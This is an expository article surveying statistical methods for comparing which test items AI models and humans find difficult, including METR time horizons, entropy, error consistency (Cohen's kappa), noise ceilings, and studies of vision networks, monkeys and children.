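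For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post's author calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen tasks, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. The author concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. People who work on METR's analysis disputed this in the comments, pointing out that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, easy and hard, so differences in difficulty already flatten the slope. The author accepted that METR's figure had been wrongly described as applying to tasks of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. One likely reason the two models differ is that the author treated estimated human times as exact, so any error in them looked like a real difference in difficulty.

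The relationship between human time and difficulty for a model may also not be a straight line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated its shape from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Difficulty rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

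METR published its own analysis of these assumptions in 2026. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few research tasks it did well on. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and describes human time as "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models".

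In one of METR's checks, the analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, as one would expect from better results, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make it shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter one.

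Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. At that level of noise, if one person attempts a one-hour task and another a two-hour task, the one-hour task will take longer about 27% of the time. This noise hardly matters when the tasks range from seconds to days, and ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It matters more for item-level comparison, which tests whether a model fails on the harder of two similar tasks.

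### Spread of answers

People's answers tend to scatter when they don't know which is right. The usual measure of this scatter is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of people who choose a given answer, and the sum covers every answer that someone chose. For the sheep riddle, 60% say nine and 40% say eight, so H = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.97 bits. If everyone agrees, H is 0. With four options, H reaches its maximum of 2 bits when a quarter of the people choose each option.

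Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it can be calculated without an answer key. For the same reason, entropy and facility can give different estimates of an item's difficulty, as these invented items show.

| Item | Right answer | Wrong answers | Facility | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep riddle | 60% | 40% on one answer | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Question with scattered guesses | 60% | 13.3% on each of three answers | 0.60 | 1.60 |
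| Easy question | 95% | 5% on one answer | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Very effective trick question | 5% | 95% on one answer | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The last two items have the same entropy, though one is very easy and nearly everyone gets the other wrong. Low entropy shows only that most people gave the same answer, which may be wrong.

High entropy can come from ambiguity as well as difficulty. Suppose a researcher shows people a turquoise tile and asks whether it is blue or green. Everyone answers immediately, and half say blue and half say green. The entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers, but nobody has made a mistake. Ambiguity may also explain the high entropy of the sentence pair about a stadium in Lalor and colleagues' study.

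More time or expertise can help distinguish difficult items from ambiguous ones. People who check their work on a difficult sum should converge on one answer. On an ambiguous item they may still disagree, and careful readers may disagree more because they notice the second interpretation. A model's minority answer to an ambiguous item is therefore weak evidence that the model has made an error.

Agreement between raters raises the same problem when the task is marking written work. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's answers to ten short questions. Hardy treated a question as harder to mark if human markers agreed less about it. The level of human agreement had no observed effect on how well the models did, and some of the questions that people found easiest to mark were among the hardest for the models. With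 only ten questions, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Human markers may also disagree because the marking rules are vague, in which case a difference between a model's scores and theirs doesn't necessarily mean that the work was difficult for the model to mark.

### Levels assigned by examiners and authors

The easiest way to measure difficulty is to ask someone who knows the subject. Question writers often label test questions easy, medium or hard, and examiners may give harder questions more points, as in the Korean entrance exam. Such a label is a prediction of how well a group of people will do. It also reflects what the writer thinks pupils have studied, and sometimes the need to include a certain number of easy questions in an exam.

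Experts can misjudge an item because they already know how to solve it. An examiner might rate the riddle as easy because the solution takes one step, and the sum as harder because it takes 29 additions, while students' answers would give the opposite order. Levels are also coarse. If an author sorts 500 problems evenly into five levels, the levels can't show which problem is harder in about a fifth of all possible pairs.

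Some of METR's tasks have both an expert estimate of their length and a later measured time, which allows a check on a related kind of judgement. By METR's analysis, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, while 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three. The estimates were thus only somewhat less accurate than timing one person. But this check covers only tasks that somebody finished, and METR often relies on estimates for tasks that nobody did. Those estimates could well be less accurate.

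### Difficulty predicted by language models

If language models could predict which questions students find hard, researchers could estimate human difficulty without testing students. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested this with more than 20 models on questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college-admission test. The models received each question with its correct answer and predicted how difficult it was. The researchers compared these predictions with student data by rank correlation, which is 1 if the two difficulty rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

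GPT-4.1 did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 over the four exams. The newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34, and the average for all models was 0.28. Predictions were better for SAT mathematics, at 0.41 on average, than for the medical exam, at 0.13.

The models' predictions agreed more with one another than with the students' results. Averaging many models' predictions may not remove the error, because the models share much of it. This shared error also makes predicted difficulty, like difficulty fitted to models' own answers, a poor measure for comparing models with people.

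Li, Chen and colleagues also fitted a Rasch model to the models' own right and wrong answers. The resulting difficulties had rank correlations with student difficulty of 0.13 for the medical exam and up to 0.39 for SAT mathematics, about the same as those for an average model's predictions. A ceiling effect partly explains the low correlations. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were each solved by more than 90% of the models, which leaves little variation for estimating difficulty. Telling a model to answer like a weak student barely helped, typically changing its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

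Li, Chen and colleagues asked each model to predict difficulty with no role and then as a weak, an average and a strong student. Averaging the four predictions improved accuracy, raising GPT-5's rank correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this to averaging out random variation, since no single role gave reliable gains.

In a follow-up that included newer models, *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label reading and writing questions from a college-admission test as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4 labelled only three of the 65 hard questions in the test set correctly and labelled 37 of them easy. GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 labelled 28 correctly. Longer reasoning made GPT-5's labels worse.

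Part of this failure is a shift of the whole scale. At default settings, GPT-5 called most of the questions easy, but its labels still had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true levels, not far below GPT-4.1's 0.50. The failure therefore matters less to researchers who need only a rough order of difficulty. The study isn't fully independent of the earlier one, as the two share several authors and apparently many of the same questions.

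The best predictor in Wang and colleagues' tests was ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that they had trained on about 1,000 questions with known difficulty levels. It scored 0.63, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.58, on a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more heavily. This approach reduces the need for student data but does not remove it, because the model has to be trained on questions whose difficulty is already known.

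*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) found similar limits when it tested ten models, with up to eight kinds of instructions, on 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. In the setting the researchers judged best for each model, rank correlations with official student-based difficulties ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. The models generally underestimated difficulty. Predicting the average difficulty for every question gave a smaller typical error than any model did, although it cannot show which questions are harder.

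In ENEM mathematics, students found questions with figures or tables easier on average than those without, but the models' predictions showed almost no difference. However, Brant and colleagues gave the models written descriptions instead of the figures, and some descriptions contained mistakes, so the models were judging a different version of the questions from the one the students had answered.

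## How to measure whether a model and people find the same items hard

Once researchers know how hard people find each item, they can compare a model's results with those difficulties at different levels of detail. The coarsest measure is a single correlation across the whole test, and the finest compares the wrong answers that the model and people choose. The finer measures need many errors, and models make fewer as they improve.

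### Correlation between facility and correctness

A model that answers every item once produces a row of 1s and 0s. The correlation of that row with facility is

r = (F₁ − F₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

Here F₁ is the average facility of the items the model solves, F₀ is the average facility of the items it fails, s is the standard deviation of all the facilities, and q is the model's accuracy.

Models A and B from the ten-item table each solve seven items. The items A solves have an average facility of 0.76, compared with 0.22 for the items it fails, so r is 0.87. For B, the average is 0.46 for solved items and 0.90 for failed ones, so r is −0.70.

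*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) applies this measure to 160 items that test abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for some facts). People averaged 82.5% on the items that the model DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% on those it failed, a correlation of 0.53. Because 47.8% is slightly below chance, some of the failed items probably mislead people, and perhaps mislead the model in the same way. The correlation was 0.67 when the researchers replaced DeepSeek-R1's answers with the share of models that solved each item and controlled for question length.

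A correlation between a model's error rates and people's doesn't show how often the model fails. The correlation is perfect if the model makes exactly half as many errors as people on every item, and also if it makes exactly twice as many.

### Slope and intercept

Fitting a straight line to the error rates recovers this information:

model error = a + b × human error

The intercept, a, is the model's predicted error rate on an item that nobody fails. The slope, b, is how much the model's predicted error rate rises for each unit increase in the human error rate. A model that fails exactly as often as people on every item has a = 0 and b = 1.

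Suppose people fail three items 10%, 40% and 70% of the time. Model C fails them 5%, 20% and 35% of the time, so its intercept is a = 0 and its slope is b = 0.5. Model D fails them 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, so a = 0.20 and b = 1. Both models have a correlation of 1 with people, but from D's intercept we would expect it to fail a fifth of the items that everyone solves.

A straight line can also give impossible predictions. The line fitted to model A's ten answers has a slope of 1.41 and an intercept of −0.27, which would be a negative error rate. A logistic curve, like the one METR uses for time horizons, keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. The intercept is unreliable if the test contains no very easy items. The Korean exam authority, for example, publishes error rates only for questions worth three or four points, which leaves out the easiest ones.

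Park and colleagues fitted such a line to 339 of the Korean questions, using the average accuracy of many models on each one. The human error rate accounted for 27% of the variation in accuracy when the models answered with little or no written reasoning, and 18% with test-time scaling, which lets a model use more computation before it answers. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.52 and 0.42 in magnitude. The examiners' point values accounted for only 15% and 5%. The human rates come from hundreds of thousands of examinees, so their sampling error is too small to explain why the relationship isn't stronger.

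The line gives the same prediction for all items with the same human error rate. If people fail two items equally often, and a model always solves one and always fails the other, the line can at best pass halfway between them. (Park and colleagues' own measure, Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain, concerns where on the human scale a model's errors lie after extra computation.)

### Error consistency

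Error consistency compares two solvers item by item. It is an application of Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic from 1960 for measuring how well two raters agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both solvers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share that two independent solvers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree on, which is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

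Take two solvers who each get 80 of 100 items right and share 10 of their 20 errors.

| | Solver 2 right | Solver 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 right | 70 | 10 |
| Solver 1 wrong | 10 | 10 |

They match on 80 items, so observed agreement is 0.80. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. κ would be 0 if they shared only four errors, the number expected by chance, 1 if they shared all 20, and −0.25 if they shared none.

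*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ using a model in which solver 2 copies solver 1's result on some randomly chosen items and works independently on the rest. When the two solvers are equally accurate, κ is the share of results copied. Copying 37.5% of the results would, on average, produce the table above.

To compare a model with a group, researchers can calculate κ between the model and each person, then average the results. They can also use each item's facility, f, counting agreement as f if the model solves the item and 1 − f if the model fails it. By this method, κ is 0.49 for model A and −0.40 for model B.

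Although κ corrects for chance, it still depends on accuracy. Two solvers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ must disagree on at least a fraction |p₁ − p₂| of the items, so observed agreement can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. If a person is right 90% of the time and a model 50%, observed agreement is at most 0.6, and the agreement expected by chance is 0.5. κ can then be at most 0.2, even if the model fails every item that the person fails.

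### People and image classifiers in 2020

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* to find out whether neural networks recognise objects the way people do. They reasoned that two solvers with the same strategy should fail on the same images. If two solvers shared no more errors than expected by chance, that would count against a shared strategy, although sharing more would not prove one.

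The researchers used existing data from experiments in which people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Ten people each classified 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Two people classified ordinary photographs. Sixteen convolutional networks, then the standard type of image classifier, classified the same images.

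The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, but their agreement with people was close to chance on line drawings and cue-conflict images. For those two kinds of image, networks that did better on ImageNet agreed no more with people. On the cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

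Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies. The low κ values are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the accuracies were so far apart. People averaged about 78% on cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 scored 18%, with the object's shape counted as the right answer. With those accuracies, κ could not have exceeded about 0.12, and ResNet-50 reached more than half of that. The accuracy gap is itself an important difference between people and the network, but κ isn't needed to detect it.

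The same problem affects another of their results. A network trained to rely more on shape reached a κ of 0.195 with people on these images. Relying on shape probably also made it more accurate by this scoring, which would have raised the highest κ it could reach.

These networks are long outdated, and agreement has risen since. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with distorted images, reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. *More Accurate, Less Human* found that 34 of 45 models recognised silhouettes more accurately than people did. Four of these 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level. But the test had only 80 silhouettes, so a model with 90% accuracy made eight errors.

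### How many items a study needs

For several years researchers usually published κ without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues calculate one by bootstrapping. They draw 160 images at random from a test of 160, allowing repeats, and recalculate κ. They do this thousands of times and use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Klein and colleagues applied this method to a larger 2021 study by Geirhos and others, which covered 52 networks and 17 kinds of image distortion. People still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them, so the gap between people and machines is probably real. Every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, but on average about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order when the images were resampled, so the uncertainty mainly affects networks with similar scores. On Brain-Score, a leaderboard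 that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any network ranked second to tenth could have been the second most consistent with people.

Comparing κ values reliably takes many items. For the two solvers with a κ of 0.375, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.60 with 100 items and from about 0.30 to 0.45 with 1,000. If a second model's κ with people is really 0.05 higher, then by the standard formula for large samples, it takes about 4,000 items to shrink the margin of error on the difference to 0.05, and about twice as many to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Testing both models on the same items usually reduces the number of items needed somewhat.

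Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per solver and an accuracy of about 75%, with a maximum of 90%. That many trials is practical for a model but tiring for a person, and many good tests have fewer than 1,000 items. A study with 100 or 200 items can show that a model differs greatly from people, but it can rarely show which of two similar models is closer to them.

### Agreement on wrong answers

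Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two systems with nearly the same accuracy, where one mistakes bears for cats and the other mistakes them for books. The paper's measure, misclassification agreement, applies κ only to the items that both solvers get wrong and counts only identical wrong answers as matches. If two solvers both get the same ten items wrong, give the same wrong answer on six, and would match on three by chance, their misclassification agreement is (0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.43.

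A model and people can find the same items hard but give different wrong answers. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared both difficulty and wrong answers on distorted images. When they reduced the contrast, people and networks largely agreed on which images were too faint to recognise, but guessed different objects. People and a model can therefore find the same images hard because the images contain too little information, even if they process images differently.

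If many people answer each item, and the model answers it many times, researchers can compare the full spread of wrong answers. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ h log₂(h / a) + ½ Σ m log₂(m / a)

Here h is the share of people's wrong answers that fall on a given option, m is the same share for the model, and a is the average of h and m. The sums cover all the wrong options. D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the model and people never choose the same wrong option.

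| Wrong answers on | Option B | Option C | Option D | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Model E | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Model F | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.18 |

*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models' answers with children's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the model never chooses an option that some people choose. Unlike the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, it therefore needs smoothing.

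Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models' wrong answers with students' on 3,202 four-option school questions. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did so on 52% of its 1,781 errors, and one of the largest, with 72 billion, did so on 59% of its 435. The models therefore made similar kinds of mistakes, despite very different accuracies.

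It is useful to compare a model's errors with students' errors as well as with random choice, because students don't always choose the most common wrong answer either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 30% of students choose wrong option B, 20% choose wrong option C and 15% choose wrong option D, so B accounts for only 46% of the students' errors (30 / 65). A model that chose the most common error 59% of the time on questions like this would be more predictable than the students.

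Some of the apparent agreement or disagreement between models and people may also come from the answer format. When Liu and colleagues scored the text of each option separately instead of having the model choose a letter, the largest model's figure fell from 59% to 43%. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) found a modest rank correlation of 0.315 between the rates at which models and people chose each wrong option on about 500 reading questions.

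Another measure covers both right and wrong answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use the probabilities that two models give to every option to calculate how often the models would choose the same one, then correct for chance as κ does. Two models that give an option 49% and 51% count as nearly identical, even if their top answers differ. Goel and colleagues designed the measure to compare models with each other, but it could compare a model with people if the shares of people choosing each option replaced one model's probabilities.

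### How noise weakens agreement

Chance affects the model's results as well as the facilities, since a model may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. The reliability of a set of measurements is the share of their variation across items that reflects real differences instead of chance. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the standard formula for the effect on a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(human reliability × model reliability)

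If the true correlation is 0.80 and the reliabilities are 0.90 for people and 0.50 for the model, the observed correlation is about 0.54.

Reliability depends on the range of the items' difficulty as well as the number of people who answer them. Suppose 20 people answer each item, and the true facilities are spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95. Even a model whose success rates matched the true facilities perfectly would have an expected correlation of 0.94 with the measured ones. If the true facilities ran only from 0.80 to 0.95, the expected correlation would be 0.51, because chance differences between items would be larger than the real ones.

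Noise in the human data can also make a model appear to fail on easy items when it doesn't. If a model fails each item exactly as often as people do, the true line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. With a human reliability of 0.6 and an average error rate of 40%, the fitted slope falls to 0.6 and the intercept rises to 0.16. The line wrongly predicts that the model will fail 16% of the items that everyone solves.

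### Floor and ceiling effects

A floor effect occurs when a solver gets nearly everything wrong, and a ceiling effect when it gets nearly everything right. In both cases the results hardly vary, so they contain little information about which items are harder. If two solvers each make one error on 100 items, κ is 1 if they fail the same item and −0.01 if they don't. If one solver makes no errors, κ is 0 whichever items the other gets wrong.

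Strong models now make few or no errors on many tests. In Park and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% with extra computation, making two errors on 339 items. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) had to exclude arithmetic from one comparison because every reasoning model solved every item. On another of its tasks, each model made only five to eight errors.

Floor effects can also occur in the human data. In their 2026 study, Xu and colleagues sorted the images by how much each distortion reduced people's accuracy, and excluded those on which people were only guessing. Among the remaining images, convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers (a newer type of network) did when the distortion was moderate, but less when it was severe. An average over all difficulty levels would have hidden this reversal.

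The usual remedy is to choose items hard enough that a strong model makes more errors, but not so hard that people solve none of them.

### The limit on right-or-wrong outcomes

Model A fails only the hardest items, so its failures fit people's order of difficulty perfectly. Yet its correlation with facility is only 0.87. It can't reach 1 because each answer is either right or wrong while facility takes many values, so the points can't lie on a straight line. If the items' facilities are spread evenly over some range, the highest possible correlation is √(3q(1 − q)), where q is again the model's accuracy.

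The table shows this limit and the number of items needed to estimate a κ of 0.375 to within about 0.07 when two solvers have equal accuracy.

| Accuracy | Errors per 100 items | Highest possible correlation | Items needed for κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.87 | 700 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.69 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.52 | 1,700 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.17 | 15,000 |

A model's accuracy limits how high its correlation with human difficulty can be, so a correlation of 0.17 could mean perfect agreement for a model at 99% accuracy and very weak agreement for one at 50%. The limit also depends on the mix of items, and is higher when a few items are much harder than the rest. DeepSeek-R1 must have solved about 89% of the abductive reasoning items. At that accuracy, the limit would be 0.54 for evenly spread facilities, and perhaps nearer 0.8 with a long tail of hard items. Its correlation of 0.53 is therefore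 stronger evidence of agreement than it first appears.

One way to avoid this limit is to calculate how often a randomly chosen item that the model solves is easier for people than a randomly chosen item that it fails. The figure is 100% for model A, 0% for model B and about 50% for a model whose errors are unrelated to human difficulty. It is still very uncertain when the model makes only one or two errors.

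### Noise ceilings and repeated runs

A noise ceiling is the highest agreement that a study could observe given the randomness in its human data. For a correlation, researchers usually estimate it in four steps:

1. Split the cohort at random into two halves and calculate each item's facility in each half.
2. Correlate the two sets of facilities across items. Call the result r, and average it over many random splits.
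3. Estimate the reliability of the full cohort as 2r / (1 + r), the Spearman–Brown formula. This step is necessary because each half has only half as many people.
4. Take the square root, which gives the correlation that a model with no noise of its own could reach.

If r is 0.60, the reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. A model with a correlation of 0.60 therefore reaches 69% of the ceiling. The ceiling is lower when the model's results are also noisy. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) allows for this by also measuring how well ten versions of the same model agree.

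The ceiling for a model's correlation with half of the respondents is the square root of the correlation between the two halves, not that correlation itself. Both halves contain sampling noise, but a fixed prediction has none, so it can match one half better than the other half does. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used a model to predict how strongly answers to survey questions would vary with people's ideology. The predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with half of the respondents, while the two halves had a correlation of only 0.35 with each other. The ceiling in this case is √0.35, or 0.59.

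A model's error consistency with people can also exceed the average κ between two people, which studies often treat as a ceiling. If everyone in the cohort had the same ability and made independent errors, two people answering the ten items in the earlier table would have an expected κ of 0.34. Model A's κ with those people would be 0.49, because it reliably solves the items that most people solve, while each person also makes some unusual errors. A κ above the ceiling therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more human than people are.

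Running a model several times on each item reduces noise in its results and gives a success rate instead of a single 0 or 1. *LEVANTE-bench* compares how easy each item is for children with the share of runs in which a model answers it correctly. If a model's chance of solving each item exactly equalled the item's true facility, then on a long test with the same mix of facilities as the ten-item table, its expected correlation with facility would be 0.58 after one run, 0.85 after five, 0.91 after ten and 0.95 after 20.

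Measuring small changes in accuracy on single items takes more runs. *The Illusion of Robustness* measured how irrelevant text affected models' accuracy on each question, using 20 runs with the text and 20 without it. When the researchers split the runs in half, the two sets of results had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test.

Extra runs don't help if a model gives the same answer every time, and they can't replace extra items. Ten runs on 100 items produce 1,000 answers, but they still cover only 100 items, and another 100 might give a different result.

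## Agreement between tasks and disagreement within them

The same tasks can be hard for people and for a model, even when the hard items within each task differ. The table gives invented results for three tasks of three items each, showing the share of people who solve each item and the share of runs in which models G and H solve it.

| Task | Item | People | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
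| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Vocabulary | 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Vocabulary | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Arithmetic | 6 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Puzzles | 7 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Puzzles | 8 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Puzzles | 9 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

People average 85% in vocabulary, 65% in arithmetic and 45% on the puzzles. Both models average 90%, 70% and 50%, so each model's task averages have a correlation of 1 with people's. Within every task, however, G does best on the item people find hardest, and its scores have a correlation of −1 with people's. H does equally well on all three items of a task, so its scores within a task are unrelated to human difficulty.

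Pooling the nine items hides the disagreement within tasks. The pooled correlation is 0.60 for G and 0.89 for H, because the tasks differ from one another more than the items within each task do. To measure agreement within tasks, researchers can subtract each task's average from its items' values before correlating them, or calculate a separate correlation for each task.

Averages also agree more easily than single items do. Suppose a model's success rate on each item differs from people's by a random amount, typically 20 percentage points. Over 100 items these differences mostly cancel, and the two averages typically differ by only two points.

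### Objects and single images

Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*, found this kind of split when they tested people, macaque monkeys and neural networks on 24 objects. They made 100 images of each object by placing a 3D model of it, at a random angle, size and position, in front of an unrelated background. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose which of two objects it showed, such as a zebra or a dog. The 24 objects formed 276 such pairs.

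The researchers collected 927,296 answers from 1,472 crowd workers and 836,117 from five monkeys, which used tablets in their cages and earned juice for correct choices. They also tested six convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, after retraining each network's last layer to recognise the 24 objects.

A viewer who often chooses "dog" will get most dogs right without being good at recognising them. Rajalingham and colleagues allowed for this by using a sensitivity index:

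d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of dogs that the viewer calls dogs, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that the viewer calls dogs. Z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, and d′ is Z for the hit rate minus Z for the false-alarm rate. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. With 84% hits and 50% false alarms, it is 1 − 0 = 1.

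The researchers then correlated these scores with the crowd's. For the object-level comparison, they averaged the scores over all the images of each object. For the image-level comparison, they used 240 of the images, with about 1,400 human answers to each, and subtracted each object's average from its images' scores. In the most detailed version, they scored each image against every wrong alternative.

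| Correlation with the crowd | Inception-v3 network | Five monkeys | Five other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of objects | above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Single images | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Single images, by wrong alternative | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The networks matched people at least as well as the monkeys did on object pairs, but on single images the monkeys were clearly closer to people than Inception-v3, the best-matching network. Noisier image-level data can't explain the networks' drop, because Rajalingham and colleagues divided every correlation by the reliability of the two sets of scores, so a perfect match would always be 1. Object averages also leave out the differences between images of the same object, which made up 52% of the variation in people's image scores.

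The networks differed from people in much the same way. Networks of other designs shared 70% of the explainable variation in Inception-v3's differences from people, while the monkeys shared only 39%. Changing the training images altered these differences more than changing the design did, but none of the changes tested significantly improved agreement with people. Training a network only on computer-made images like those in the test reduced agreement.

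Networks that were more accurate at the task agreed better with people on individual images, with a correlation of 0.97 across the few designs tested. Geirhos and colleagues later found that networks with better ImageNet accuracy did not agree more with people on line drawings or cue-conflict images, so the trend may depend on the kind of image.

The networks tested in 2018 are now old, but later work supports the monkey results. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports image-by-image correlations with people of 0.77 for macaques and 0.73 for marmosets, a much smaller monkey. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a 2026 commentary on a newer experiment, reports that monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while people were closer to networks that learn to match images with language. Training data may therefore explain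 part of the gap that Rajalingham and colleagues found.

### Children and vision-language models

*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares vision-language models with children on three scales: whole tasks, items within a task, and the answers chosen on each item. The data come from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, of whom 1,020 were in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. They gave 309,108 responses in six multiple-choice tasks:

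- **Mathematics** covers recognising numbers, comparing them, arithmetic and fractions.
- **Matrix reasoning** asks which picture completes a three-by-three pattern.
- **Theory of mind** tests what children understand about the beliefs and feelings of characters in a story.
- **Mental rotation** asks which of two shapes is a turned copy of the original, when the other is its mirror image.
- **Sentence understanding** asks which of four pictures fits a sentence.
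- **Vocabulary** asks which of four pictures fits a word.

The researchers tested 19 open models with 256 million to 38 billion parameters and three commercial models: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. LEVANTE, the project that built the tasks, gives children items suited to their ability, so the researchers estimated item difficulty with item response theory (IRT) models instead of using the raw share of children who answered each item correctly. In most cases they used a Rasch model with a floor for guessing. They used the same IRT models to estimate how every child would have done on every item, including items the child never saw.

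The tasks that were hard for children were generally hard for the models too, and this agreement was stronger for larger and more accurate models. But even for the commercial models, it was significantly below the noise ceiling, which the researchers estimated by splitting the children into random halves 1,000 times. Most of this gap seems to come from vocabulary, where the models did very well, and mental rotation, where they did very badly.

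This correlation uses only six points, one per task. If a model's correlation with children were 0.80 across six tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from −0.03 to 0.98. Splitting the children into halves doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because both halves took the same six tasks, and a different set might give a different result. The answer format alone can also make some tasks look easier. A model that guessed throughout would score about 50% in mental rotation, which has two options, and 25% in the tasks with four.

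Within tasks, the correlations between how easy an item was for children and how often a model solved it were mostly positive but small, and slightly higher for larger models. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every mathematics item in this comparison, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation for them. Some low correlations in other tasks are hard to interpret. In mental rotation, all the models were close to chance, so their success rates contained little besides noise. Theory of mind had only a few dozen items, and with 40 items a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.31.

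Language may also have lowered the correlations, because a word that is hard in Spanish may be easy in English. In the main comparison, the models answered the English versions of the tasks, while two thirds of the children lived in Colombia.

Results by item type help explain why the correlations were small. The researchers compared each solver's success on each type with that solver's average for the whole task. By this measure, children did better than models on addition and on finding a missing number, but much worse on multiplication and fractions. Schools teach fractions years after addition, so a young child may have had no lessons on fractions, whereas a model's training text probably contains plenty of both. The hardest mathematics items for the models involved counting objects in a picture.

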